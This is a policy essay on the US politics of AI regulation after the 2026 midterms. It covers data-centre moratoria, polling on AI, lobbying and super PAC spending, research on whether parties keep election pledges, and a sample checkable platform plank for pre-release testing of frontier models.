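The argument for stopping construction is that fewer data centres should mean slower AI progress, which would give legislators and safety researchers more time. Developers need large data centres to train frontier models and to run the experiments that lead to better ones, and these can't be built in a few weeks. Officials can also refuse a planning application without understanding AI models.

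The usual objection to blocking a data centre is that it will be built somewhere else. This is nearly always true when a town blocks one and mostly true when a state does. If New York refuses a data centre and a model is trained in Ohio instead, New Yorkers can use the model or be harmed by its misuse just as easily. A national moratorium would be harder to avoid, but companies could still build abroad, for example in the Gulf states, where American inspectors might find it harder to see what was happening inside the data centres.

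Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez anticipated this, so their bill would ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without comparable safeguards. The ban would matter because American companies design most of the best AI chips, but it would hurt allies as well as rivals. Britain has no law on frontier models, so it could lose access to American chips. China would keep building with its own chips, which are less efficient but improving.

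The moratorium would also leave existing data centres running. A developer that couldn't get more computing power could raise its prices, serve fewer customers and use the spare chips for training. It would have a strong reason to do so if it thought a rival was about to overtake it. The moratorium might therefore slow the everyday use of AI in offices and hospitals before it slowed the development of frontier models, which is what safety campaigners mostly want to slow.

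A national moratorium with export controls would probably slow frontier development somewhat after a year or two, as existing sites filled up. A local ban would hardly slow it, though it may be a good decision for nearby residents. A party that wants to slow frontier development would do better to regulate model training directly. Building permits could help with that. Markey's certificate covers energy, the environment and the local economy, but Congress could add a condition that the operator of a very large site report its biggest training runs and let inspectors in.

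## Whether a broad AI platform wins votes, and who shapes it

By August 2026, candidates in both parties were running advertisements against data centres, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). A party writing its 2028 platform has to decide how much else to address alongside public anger over data centres, and in particular whether rules for the most dangerous models belong in the same programme as measures on electricity bills.

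### The dispute over breadth

Few people will choose a candidate because of a promise about testing frontier models. But a parent might care about chatbots, an electrician about construction work and a pensioner about the power bill. A party that addresses all of these in one programme can win support from all these groups, including for safety policies they would never have asked for.

Some people also favour broad AI policy because they think there is little time. Nick Penniman, the founder of the political reform group Issue One, said a week after the midterms that he understood "the idea of starting with kids" but "we need to go big". He wants product liability rules and a federal agency that can evaluate AI systems before companies deploy them (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

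The opposing view is that each policy in a platform attracts opponents as well as supporters. A token tax gives any business that uses AI a reason to fight the whole programme, age checks worry privacy campaigners, and a moratorium on data centres angers the building trades. Someone who objects only to the tax may end up working against safety testing too. Popular policies may also crowd out more serious ones. The crowd that cheered Cait Conley's vow to ban data centres heard nothing about loss of control, and a politician with one year to pass something will probably start with the policies that drew applause.

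New York's RAISE Act is a partial test. The 55 organisations behind it had very different interests, yet Bores told Gioino that "the opposition was always the same", a small part of Silicon Valley that wanted no regulation. If that is right, the breadth of the coalition did not bring the bill more opponents. But the bill covered only frontier models, so electricity companies and small employers had no reason to oppose it. A party platform can't be that narrow, because it has to take a position on each subject its supporters care about.

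The coalition also failed to protect the bill's strongest provisions. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* describes the text as severely weakened. So the RAISE Act is decent evidence that groups with different priorities will support a safety law, but we can infer little from it about what would happen if one law were written to satisfy them all.

### Agreeing with a policy and voting on it

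Most Americans agree with those who want rules for AI. In the AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64% of adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. AP-NORC's own summary, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), gives equal prominence to human control and protecting workers.

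Human control of AI is already as popular an issue as jobs, which suggests that safety doesn't need to be tied to a more popular issue to win support. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports another October poll, in which more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

Respondents didn't have to give anything up when answering these questions, though, so they could call human control very important and then vote entirely on the price of food. AI does much worse when pollsters make people choose between issues. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a poll commissioned for Bores's new organisation, Who Decides, in which AI came last of 13 issues that voters said they cared about, although half of the same voters said it was moving too fast. The result is more believable because Bores's side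 paid for the poll and had good reason to hope for a better ranking.

| Poll | Who and when | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg | Americans, February–March 2026 | Whether government has done enough to regulate AI | 65% "too little" |
| AP-NORC | Adults, September 2026 | Speed of AI development | 64% "too fast" |
| Who Decides | 1,502 registered voters, September 2026 | Which of 13 issues voters care about | AI last |
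| NBC News | Voters, October 2026 | Most important issue facing the country | 3% AI data centres |
| CBS News exit polls | Midterm voters, November 2026 | Whether AI data centres were a factor in their vote | Major factor for over half |
| Cygnal | Voters, after the midterms | What drove their vote | 1% AI |

The last two rows are compatible because the pollsters asked different questions. A voter can name several major factors but only one main reason. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) notes that data centres were not the most important issue. Cygnal, a Republican firm, found AI at the bottom of its list.

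Suppose 300,000 people vote in a House district and 1% of them, or 3,000 people, choose a candidate based on AI policy. A candidate who wins this group 70% to 30% gains a 1,200-vote lead from it, or 0.4% of the total vote, which would matter only in a very close race.

However, the 1% probably understates how much AI mattered to voters. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) points out that voters' main complaint about data centres is the price of electricity, and that the largest group in the NBC poll named the cost of living as their top concern, which would include people furious about their power bills. This is the best electoral argument for a broad programme, because it connects AI to an issue that does decide elections. But it helps the energy plank far more than the testing plank, and a party could win on electricity bills without many of its new voters noticing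 the rest of the programme.

Cygnal's respondents put AI companies and data centres among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on, alongside health insurers and drug companies. So a party may have more freedom to act on AI after an election than AI's influence on votes suggests.

Poll results also depend on how the question is worded. Harbath, in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, reports that 81% of voters consider it at least important for the 2028 presidential contenders to offer a clear plan that covers both regulating AI and protecting jobs. This is weak evidence that voters want a broad platform, because the question joined two subjects and a person who cared only about jobs would have said yes. The newsletter Transformer ran its own poll under the headline "Voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown". "Slowdown" could mean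 the voluntary pact that Bores suggested or the legal halt that Sanders wants, and a candidate would need to know how many voters remain in favour once they hear which.

Opinion on data centres may also be less settled than it looks. The Rainey Center, a policy research group, found that support swung by a net 31 points when voters learned that modern data centres recycle their water. This is probably an upper limit, because opponents in a campaign would respond at once. Brent Buchanan, Cygnal's founder, found focus groups harder to persuade. Participants called data centres "soulless" and saw no need for more of them, even after hearing that they power Netflix and satellite navigation.

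### Where the two parties' voters differ

Going into the campaign, Democrats and Republicans were almost equally likely to be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*. The Pew Research Center regularly asks this question, and in 2025 it found that more than half of Americans were more concerned than excited. Voters in the two parties still differ little on whether to put safety or innovation first. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, asked "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" Democrats chose safety over innovation by 80% to 10%, and Republicans did so by 73% to 18%.

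Democrats and Republicans differ more on regulation. In the Annenberg survey, 77% of Democrats said the government had done too little, compared with 53% of Republicans. They differ most on Donald Trump's handling of AI, which 4% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans approved of in the September poll. Another 42% of Republicans were not sure, which means that many of his own voters have not adopted his view of AI as a party position.

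A gap between the parties opened over data centres during the year. In a July poll for Politico, 53% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters opposed one within three miles of home, compared with 33% of Trump's, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*. Opposition had grown faster among Democrats. By November, Republicans had apparently moved as well. CBS found that most of them also opposed a new data centre in their area, although they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. The two polls used different questions and samples, so part of the change may not be real. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* found 63% of voters opposed to a local data centre, up 21 points from an earlier survey.

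Whether Democrats gain from any of this depends on which party voters trust. In April, 51% of Americans told The Washington Post, ABC News and Ipsos that they trusted neither party to handle AI well. The Rainey Center found the parties level on data centres, at 38% each, and Democrats one point ahead on AI. An AP-NORC poll in the autumn found little advantage for either party. The Associated Press reported that Rob Flaherty, a co-founder of the Democratic group Tomorrow Together, argued after the election that the issue had been "a jump ball" and that Democrats now led, thanks to Trump. The campaign group Climate Power claims a 21-point Democratic advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters, based on a Hart Research exit poll described in NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Both have an interest in saying Democrats lead.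 Democrats could still be ahead on data centres, where the parties' politicians disagree, without being ahead on AI in general.

### What one primary can show

Bores made AI regulation the centre of his campaign in Manhattan, and before the vote on 23 June people on both sides treated the race as the purest available test of AI as an issue. A March poll for Public First Action, which was backing him, had him on 20%, one point ahead of Micah Lasher and two ahead of Jack Schlossberg, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. He lost after outside groups spent more than $40 million on the race, the most for any House primary of the cycle.

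On the reported figures, the AI money favoured Bores, so his defeat is hard to attribute to the industry's spending. NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI* put Leading the Future's spending against him at roughly $8 million and Public First's spending for him at roughly $12 million. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, spent nearly $2 million more supporting him. Other groups supplied close to half of the total. The attacks may even have helped Bores, since NPR's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, which Michigan Public republished, judged that the heavy advertising mostly raised his profile in a crowded field.

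Bores's rivals also criticized the money supporting him. Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, and Schlossberg accused Bores in a debate of being "in the pocket of big tech". Lasher said he could regulate AI better because no big AI company was backing him. Voters who wanted strict rules therefore had at least three candidates to choose from, so the result doesn't show that Manhattan Democrats rejected regulation.

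Other factors also affected the result. The retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, endorsed Lasher, as did Governor Kathy Hochul, who had signed the RAISE Act. Schlossberg is John F. Kennedy's grandson and had Nancy Pelosi's support. Three quarters of Bores's donations came from outside New York, many of them from wealthy people worried about AI safety, so his fundraising was a poor measure of his popularity in the district.

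The primary shows that a well-known record on AI safety and a great deal of money were not enough to overcome these advantages. If AI had been what most voters cared about, he should have won. The result is almost no evidence about Republicans, general elections, or places less rich than this district, which has the highest income per head in the country. Brad Carson, who chairs Public First, warned beforehand against "reading too much" into the result, but he also said that a very narrow defeat would prove there was political support for regulation, so few outcomes would have counted against his side.

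### Checking Trahan's account of the midterms

Representative Lori Trahan, who sponsors the FRONTIER Act and wants Congress to pass it quickly, writes that voters in ten states decided more than 40 local measures on data centres in November and chose limits in all but one. She also says that voters in exit polls called AI and data centres a major factor. She concludes that "it’s obvious that candidates who promised rules on AI won".

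Her count of the local votes is right. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*, lists 27 restrictive measures that passed and 13 measures favourable to data centres that failed. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centres and other developments. Reason mentions two exceptions, but Bonatesta's list covers all 41 contests and shows only one.

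| What voters decided | Number |
|---|---|
| Approved full or partial bans | 17 |
| Approved six-month moratoriums | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules, local votes on projects or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Approved non-binding statements of opposition | 2 |
| Rejected non-binding statements of support | 7 |
| Rejected rezoning or other steps towards construction | 6 |
| Rejected a review requirement | 1 |

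These results are very one-sided, but they come from a narrow set of places. Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes, according to Trapnell (2026) in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, and four of those concerned plots of land in one town, Wilmington. Nine of the 41 had no legal force. People also tend to organise a vote where a data centre has already annoyed them. Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School saw little difference in how Democratic and Republican areas voted, which supports Trahan's view that the subject crosses party lines. No measure covered testing models or anything else in her bill.

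Her description of the exit polls is also roughly right, although the question that CBS and NBC reported was about data centres. But her conclusion is doubtful, because many candidates who promised rules lost. In Michigan's Senate race, both nominees wanted AI development to slow down, so one of them was bound to lose. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania both turned against data centres before the election, but Abbott lost and Shapiro won.

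Some individual races fit Trahan's account better. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his opponent "the face of data centers", and Annie Andrews won one in South Carolina after attacking the incumbent as "Data Center Darline". According to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia all had hard-line positions on data centres in their platforms. But Democrats gained nearly everywhere. By 5 November they had added seats in 54 state legislative chambers, and Republicans had added none. A swing that broad probably had more to do with an unpopular president than with data centres.

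Newsweek had scored every member of Congress from AI sceptic to AI booster, and its *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were boosters. This means little without knowing how many of the House Republicans who kept their seats were boosters. If nine in ten House Republicans were boosters, 13 out of 15 would be slightly fewer than expected by chance.

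However, Reason cites an analysis of advertising in which Democrats who made data centres a leading campaign issue tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason attributes this to Republicans having also turned against data centres, which made it harder for Democrats to stand out on the issue. The candidates who chose this message may also have been running in harder seats. Either way, Trahan has good evidence that voters want limits on data centres, but almost none that her party won because it promised to regulate AI.

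### Who is trying to shape the text

If AI decides few votes, the people and groups who care about it most will have more influence over what a party writes. Leading the Future is the richest of these groups. Its main funders are Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* explains that Leading the Future has an affiliate for Democrats (Think Big), one for Republicans (American Mission) and a non-profit (Build American AI). The network said it had raised more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

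It follows the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, with which it shares a spokesman, Josh Vlasto. Fairshake helped remove Sherrod Brown from the Senate in 2024, but two years later Brown was back. Chow (2026) concludes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that the pro-AI super PACs struggled to turn their spending into victories.

Winning seats may not have been the only purpose of the spending. Molly White, a researcher who follows the industry's political spending, told NPR that one junior member of Congress would hardly change AI policy, and that the money was largely a message to other candidates thinking of supporting strict rules. If so, Bores's defeat did not deter many Democrats for long. Less than three months later, politicians were competing to answer Jacob Coxon's resignation with calls for legislation. The spending could still have a less visible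 effect if candidates support "guardrails" in speeches but leave strict rules out of their plans.

Public First is on the other side and wants both federal and state regulation. Its super PACs had spent $16.6 million on congressional races by June, compared with Leading the Future's $23.5 million. Anthropic's contribution makes Public First an odd champion for people who distrust the industry. Anthropic would have to obey the rules it is campaigning for, which counts in its favour, but so would its competitors, and a large firm can afford compliance more easily than a small one. A party that borrows Public First's proposals should expect the attack that Schlossberg used.

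Tomorrow Together is more interested in how Democrats talk about AI. Its programme chief, Maddie Kriger, expects "getting this right" to be critical to winning votes, and also wants the party ready to act if worse AI incidents occur in the next year. Preparing for them is sensible because an accident could make AI matter far more to voters than any poll from 2026 implies, and a party without a written AI policy would have to improvise one.

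Guardrails Action relies on threats. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October the group warned politicians they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations. Such a threat is weak in a general election because so few people base their vote on AI. It is stronger in a low-turnout primary, and stronger still on a platform committee, where a few determined members can force a vote.

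OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent, Alphabet, also spent a combined $50.9 million lobbying Congress in 2025, more than all the AI-focused super PACs had spent on congressional races by June 2026. Michael Beckel of Issue One told NPR that campaign money "really helps shape who is at the table" when politicians write legislation.

House Democrats have given their commission on AI the job of shaping the party's AI policy. Goldstein, writing for The Lever, reviewed campaign finance records and found that the five-person commission was full of Democrats who had received outsized support this election cycle from AI-linked super PACs, executives and investors. To Goldstein, the spending seems intended to shape the party's policy. That suspicion is reasonable, but the donations don't show that the members have done what the donors wanted, because donors often give to politicians who already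 agree with them or who sit on relevant committees.

The commission's record so far is some evidence against the suspicion. Its co-chairs rejected the June draft on preemption, although Leading the Future says it wants a single national standard. They may have objected only to that particular bargain. The framework that Ted Lieu promised by the end of the year will be a better test, especially if it specifies who can stop a dangerous release and who pays when a model causes harm, because those provisions would cost the donors most.

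## Whether platform promises become law

Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2017), in *The Fulfillment of Parties’ Election Pledges*, followed more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries and found that parties that went on to govern kept a clear majority of theirs, at least in part. Yet in 31 of the 33 countries covered by an international survey, more people disagreed than agreed that members of parliament try to keep their election promises. The share of pledges kept varies a lot with who holds power and what the party promised, and both matter for AI.

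### How researchers count kept promises

In this research, a pledge is a statement that commits a party to an action or outcome that somebody can later check. A pledge can say "we support" or "we will", provided the party is unequivocal. "We support fair treatment for all" is rhetoric, not a pledge, because no evidence could settle whether a government had achieved it. Researchers identify the pledges in each party's programme, then use laws, decrees and budget figures to rate each one as fully, partly or not fulfilled.

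In the manuscript of their article, Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016) describe tests of this method, which suggest that it can be harder to identify a pledge than to judge whether it was kept. Nine researchers read part of a Canadian Conservative manifesto and between them marked 99 statements as pledges, but any two of them agreed on only 74% of those, on average. When seven researchers used the same evidence to rate whether a sample of pledges had been kept, pairs of them agreed 93% of the time.

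By the manuscript's slightly smaller count, governing parties at least partly kept 59% of their pledges. The figure for the British governments in the sample, which held office between 1974 and 1997, was 86%. But "at least partly" is a generous standard, and a simple count gives minor and major pledges equal weight. Cowley's *The Professor Will See You Now* describes a study of the 258 pledges in the Conservatives' 2017 manifesto. Theresa May's government carried out 69% of them, or 48% when the researchers gave more weight to the pledges that the public considered central. By the end of that parliament, it had fulfilled none of the top four, which included leaving the European Union. A high average is therefore weak evidence that a party will keep a particular difficult promise, such as passing a law on frontier models.

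### Sharing power

Parties that govern alone keep more of their promises than parties in coalitions. In Sweden, the Social Democrats governed alone without a parliamentary majority and at least partly kept 87% of their pledges, while a later four-party coalition that had a majority kept 68%. Across 12 countries, after allowing for economic growth and how long each government lasted, the odds that a party in a majority coalition would keep a pledge were about a third of those for a party governing alone with a majority. If the party governing alone had an 80% chance of keeping a pledge, the party in the coalition would have about a 58% chance.

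A coalition partner can refuse to support a pledge, or demand something in return. Within coalitions, the prime minister's party was more likely than its partners to see its pledges fulfilled, and a pledge that two partners had both made had nearly twice the odds of being fulfilled. Single-party governments without a majority were about as likely to fulfil their pledges as those with one. Thomson and colleagues point out that parties governing alone without a majority are usually large and close to the political centre, which makes it hard for the other parties to unite against them.

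American presidents' parties at least partly kept over 60% of their pledges on average. That is closer to the record of coalitions than to that of single-party governments, although a president does not share the executive with another party, even when the other party controls Congress. Royed (1996), in *Testing the Mandate Model in Britain and the United States*, also found that the British Conservatives under Margaret Thatcher kept more pledges than either American party did in the Reagan years. The American cases in the 12-country study end in 2001, and the two parties have moved further apart since then.

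*Did Joe Biden keep these 99 promises* (Jacobson and Putterman, 2025) rated 33 promises as kept, 32 as compromises and 34 as broken, so Biden at least partly kept about two thirds. Most of the major laws passed in his first two years, when Democrats held both houses of Congress. He got little done with Congress in the next two years, when government was divided. But majorities in Congress don't guarantee success. After two years with Republican majorities, Donald Trump had fully or partly kept about 27% of the promises that PolitiFact was tracking, partly because Republicans disagreed among themselves about health care. Journalists selected the promises in these trackers, so the percentages are only roughly comparable with those from academic studies.

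Senate procedure also favours some AI promises over others. Most bills need the support of 60 of the 100 senators to reach a final vote, but a procedure called reconciliation lets a simple majority pass measures on taxes and spending. Biden used it for two very large laws. A Democratic president could probably use it for a token tax or a retraining fund. A power to block dangerous models is not mainly about money, so it would probably need 60 votes, including some from Republicans.

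Parties outside the White House have had a fairly high share of their pledges fulfilled, usually when they controlled Congress, as the Democrats will from January. The Democrats can therefore make progress on AI without holding the presidency, provided Trump is willing to sign their bills.

### What became of the AI promises of 2024

| Promise | Could anyone check it? | Who had to act | By December 2026 |
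|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans: repeal Biden's AI order | Yes | The president | Done on 20 January 2025 |
| Republicans: support AI development based on free speech and human flourishing | No | – | – |
| Democrats: ban AI voice impersonations | Mostly, though "impersonation" needs a definition | Congress | The party lost the election |
| Democrats: make sure workers share fairly in AI's gains | No | – | – |
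| Labour: binding rules for the most powerful models | Yes, though a very weak law would count | Parliament | No bill |

The Republicans' promise to repeal Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the easiest to keep. The order dealt with threats to civil rights, privacy and national security, according to Time, and required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The Republicans made the promise in their 2024 platform, quoted by Fortune (2024), and called the order "dangerous". Trump told a rally that he would cancel the order "on Day One", The Washington Times (2024) reported, and he did. That week he also ordered officials to review everything agencies had done under it, according to Fortune (2025).

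Trump could revoke Biden's order without Congress because Biden had issued it that way. It had lasted less than 15 months. Trump's new order said that AI should promote "human flourishing", a phrase from the other half of the Republican plank. Anyone trying to fulfil that half could do little more than repeat the phrase.

Tech Policy Press (2024) reported that AI was not a major priority in the Democrats' 92-page platform, which listed Biden's order among the administration's achievements. Most of what the party said about AI was too general to check. Center for AI Policy's *Democratic Platform Nails AI Strategy But Flubs AI Tactics* (2024) quotes passages on AI's "promise and peril" and on giving workers a voice in how employers use it. The Democrats also took credit for having asked a federal standards agency to set rigorous standards for testing before release, but they were relying on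 an order that their opponents had already promised to cancel. *Democrats neglect cyber but promise data privacy at DNC* (2024) mentions a more specific proposal, a ban on voice impersonations, but Kamala Harris lost and never had the chance to pursue it.

Labour's promise had still not led to a bill by October 2026, as Rough found, even though the party was well placed to pass one. It had won a large majority, it governed alone, and the House of Lords would not have voted down a bill from the manifesto. The commitment soon weakened. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's plans for new laws, ministers said they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for the most powerful models, but listed no AI bill. By mid-2025 they were talking about a broader bill that would also cover copyright. By October 2026 Andy Burnham was promising a "new global code" instead,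 according to Breese.

Labour has until 2029 to keep its promise, so it has not yet broken it. But Burnham has focused on an agreement that needs the consent of other governments, although the manifesto promised something his own majority could pass. Thomson and Schneider (2026) offer one possible explanation in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*. They studied 12 democracies over more than four decades and found that governments keep fewer promises in countries with more globalised economies, partly because companies can threaten to invest elsewhere. British ministers have worried about deterring AI companies. Labour also made delay easy by setting no date in the manifesto and not specifying what the companies would have to do.

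### Schumer's five aims

Chuck Schumer's SAFE Innovation Framework of June 2023 was even vaguer. Its five headings were security, accountability, foundations, explain and innovation. Under "explain", Schumer proposed to "determine what information the federal government needs" from AI developers, which is a question for legislators rather than a rule for companies. Under "foundations", AI systems would have to align with democratic values. The framework contained no bill text, deadlines or spending figures. According to the Senate Democrats' announcement, Schumer left the bills to the Senate's committees and a small group of senators from both parties.

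Schumer then held nine forums with technology executives, researchers, union leaders and campaigners. In May 2024 he and three other senators published a "roadmap" that called for at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research and asked the committees to consider laws on many subjects. So after almost a year, the job of writing the bills was back with the committees. When the Democrats lost the Senate that November, Congress had passed no general AI law.

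Detailed AI bills from other senators also failed, so the lack of bill text does not fully explain this outcome. The forums probably taught many senators about a subject they barely knew. But committee chairs who wanted to act on the framework had no draft to amend, and campaigners could not point to a missed deadline. Mark Warner's 2026 package improves on the framework by specifying duties and naming agencies.

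### Why parties stay vague

A party that writes vaguely may be protecting itself. Thomson and Schneider ran a survey experiment in which Americans read about a politician who took a position on tax breaks for companies and later voted on them. Respondents punished the politician less for breaking a vague pledge than for breaking a precise one. On a scale from 0 to 10, a politician who broke a clear promise scored about 4.4, compared with 4.9 for one who had been vague and then voted against the respondent's wishes. A politician who kept a clear promise scored about 6.8, and one who had been vague but voted as the respondent wanted scored about the same.

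Precision therefore gained the politician nothing extra, and vagueness reduced a loss of more than two points by only about half a point. The experiment concerned a fictional politician and a familiar subject. Vagueness might protect a politician more on AI, where many voters have no firm views yet.

The case for precise planks rests more on their effects inside the party and the government. A faction that cares about AI safety gains little from a promise so vague that any president could claim to have kept it. A precise plank also lets a new minister start drafting at once, without reopening the argument about what the party meant. Thomson and Schneider advise parties to promise less and to make "clear, testable commitments where governments still have real discretion".

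A party can also use a plank that is unlikely to become law to show supporters where it stands and as a starting point for bargaining. Republicans regularly promised in their platforms a constitutional amendment to ban abortion, although it would have needed unrealistically large majorities in Congress. A Democratic plank on a permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence might serve the same purposes, but the party should keep it separate from the promises it expects to fulfil within four years.

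### Rewriting "AI must be safe before release"

Anyone could agree with this sentence, and nobody could check it, because it leaves open every choice that a party has to make about testing. A checkable plank needs a named power, a covered group, a deadline, a responsible office, a cost and a revision date. For an American party in 2028, it might read as follows, with figures that are only illustrative:

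> From the president's first day in office, federal agencies will sign no new contract for a frontier model whose developer refuses independent testing. Within 100 days, the president will send Congress a bill that lets the Secretary of Commerce stop a company from using or releasing a model that could help someone kill large numbers of people or shut down essential services. The law will cover every developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI. Testers assigned by CAISI, the federal testing centre, will examine each new model before the company uses it. If the Secretary orders a company to stop using or releasing a model, a court will review the order within seven days. Testing will begin by 1 July 2030, and a levy on the covered developers will raise $200 million a year to pay for it. Congress will review the law by 1 July 2032.

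The contract rule comes first because a president could probably impose it without Congress. If the bill failed in the Senate, the party would still have kept part of its promise, although the next president could cancel the rule as easily as Trump cancelled Biden's order. The president controls whether the bill goes to Congress on time, but not whether it passes. In August 2030 a journalist could check each step separately and see whether the White House or Congress was responsible for a failure.

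The plank covers internal use because of the Hugging Face break-in. If six developers shared the levy equally, each would pay about $33 million, roughly 3% of the spending that brings a company under the law. A party could choose a different sum, but if it gives none, voters can't tell whether it plans to hire ten testers or a thousand.

Jacobson and Putterman note that a president can get credit for a specific pledge without achieving the goal behind it. Biden earned a "compromise" rating for his pledge to expand access to affordable housing, even though the shortage grew worse. Similarly, CAISI could fulfil even a plank like this by testing every model on time, but with methods that miss the most dangerous behaviour. The party should therefore also promise to publish how often models failed and what the developers had to change, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

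### Do precise planks go out of date?

AI changes so fast that a precise plank might be wrong by the time anyone can act on it. A party that adopts a platform in the summer of 2028 might not pass a law until 2030. By then a developer might be able to train a dangerous model for far less than $1 billion, and companies may update a single system every day instead of releasing separate models. Alex Bores expected most of his plan to need reworking, even though he wrote it for an election only months away. Priorities change too. Covid-19 dominated the 2020 campaign, but by 2024 voters cared more about inflation and the border.

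This is a good argument against putting technical numbers in a platform as if they were permanent, but a much weaker one against the rest of the plank. A party can decide in 2028 that a government official should be able to stop a dangerous model, that a court should review the decision quickly and that developers should pay for the tests. Those choices don't depend on how companies train models in 2030. The spending threshold and the list of tests do, so the law, unlike the FRONTIER Act, should let CAISI change them in either direction between reviews.

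Vague planks don't avoid the problem either. If Labour had promised a bill by the end of 2025 and then decided that events had made it outdated, ministers would have had to explain what had changed and what they would do instead. Without a date, they could let the commitment lapse while saying they were still considering it.

Companies could spend the years before a revision date lobbying for weaker rules. It would be worse if the law expired on that date, since opponents could end it just by blocking a vote to renew it. The existing rules should stay in force until Congress replaces them, and CAISI should publish its reasons whenever it changes a threshold. A president who wanted to abandon the policy could still appoint people who would never use the power, but would have to do so in public.
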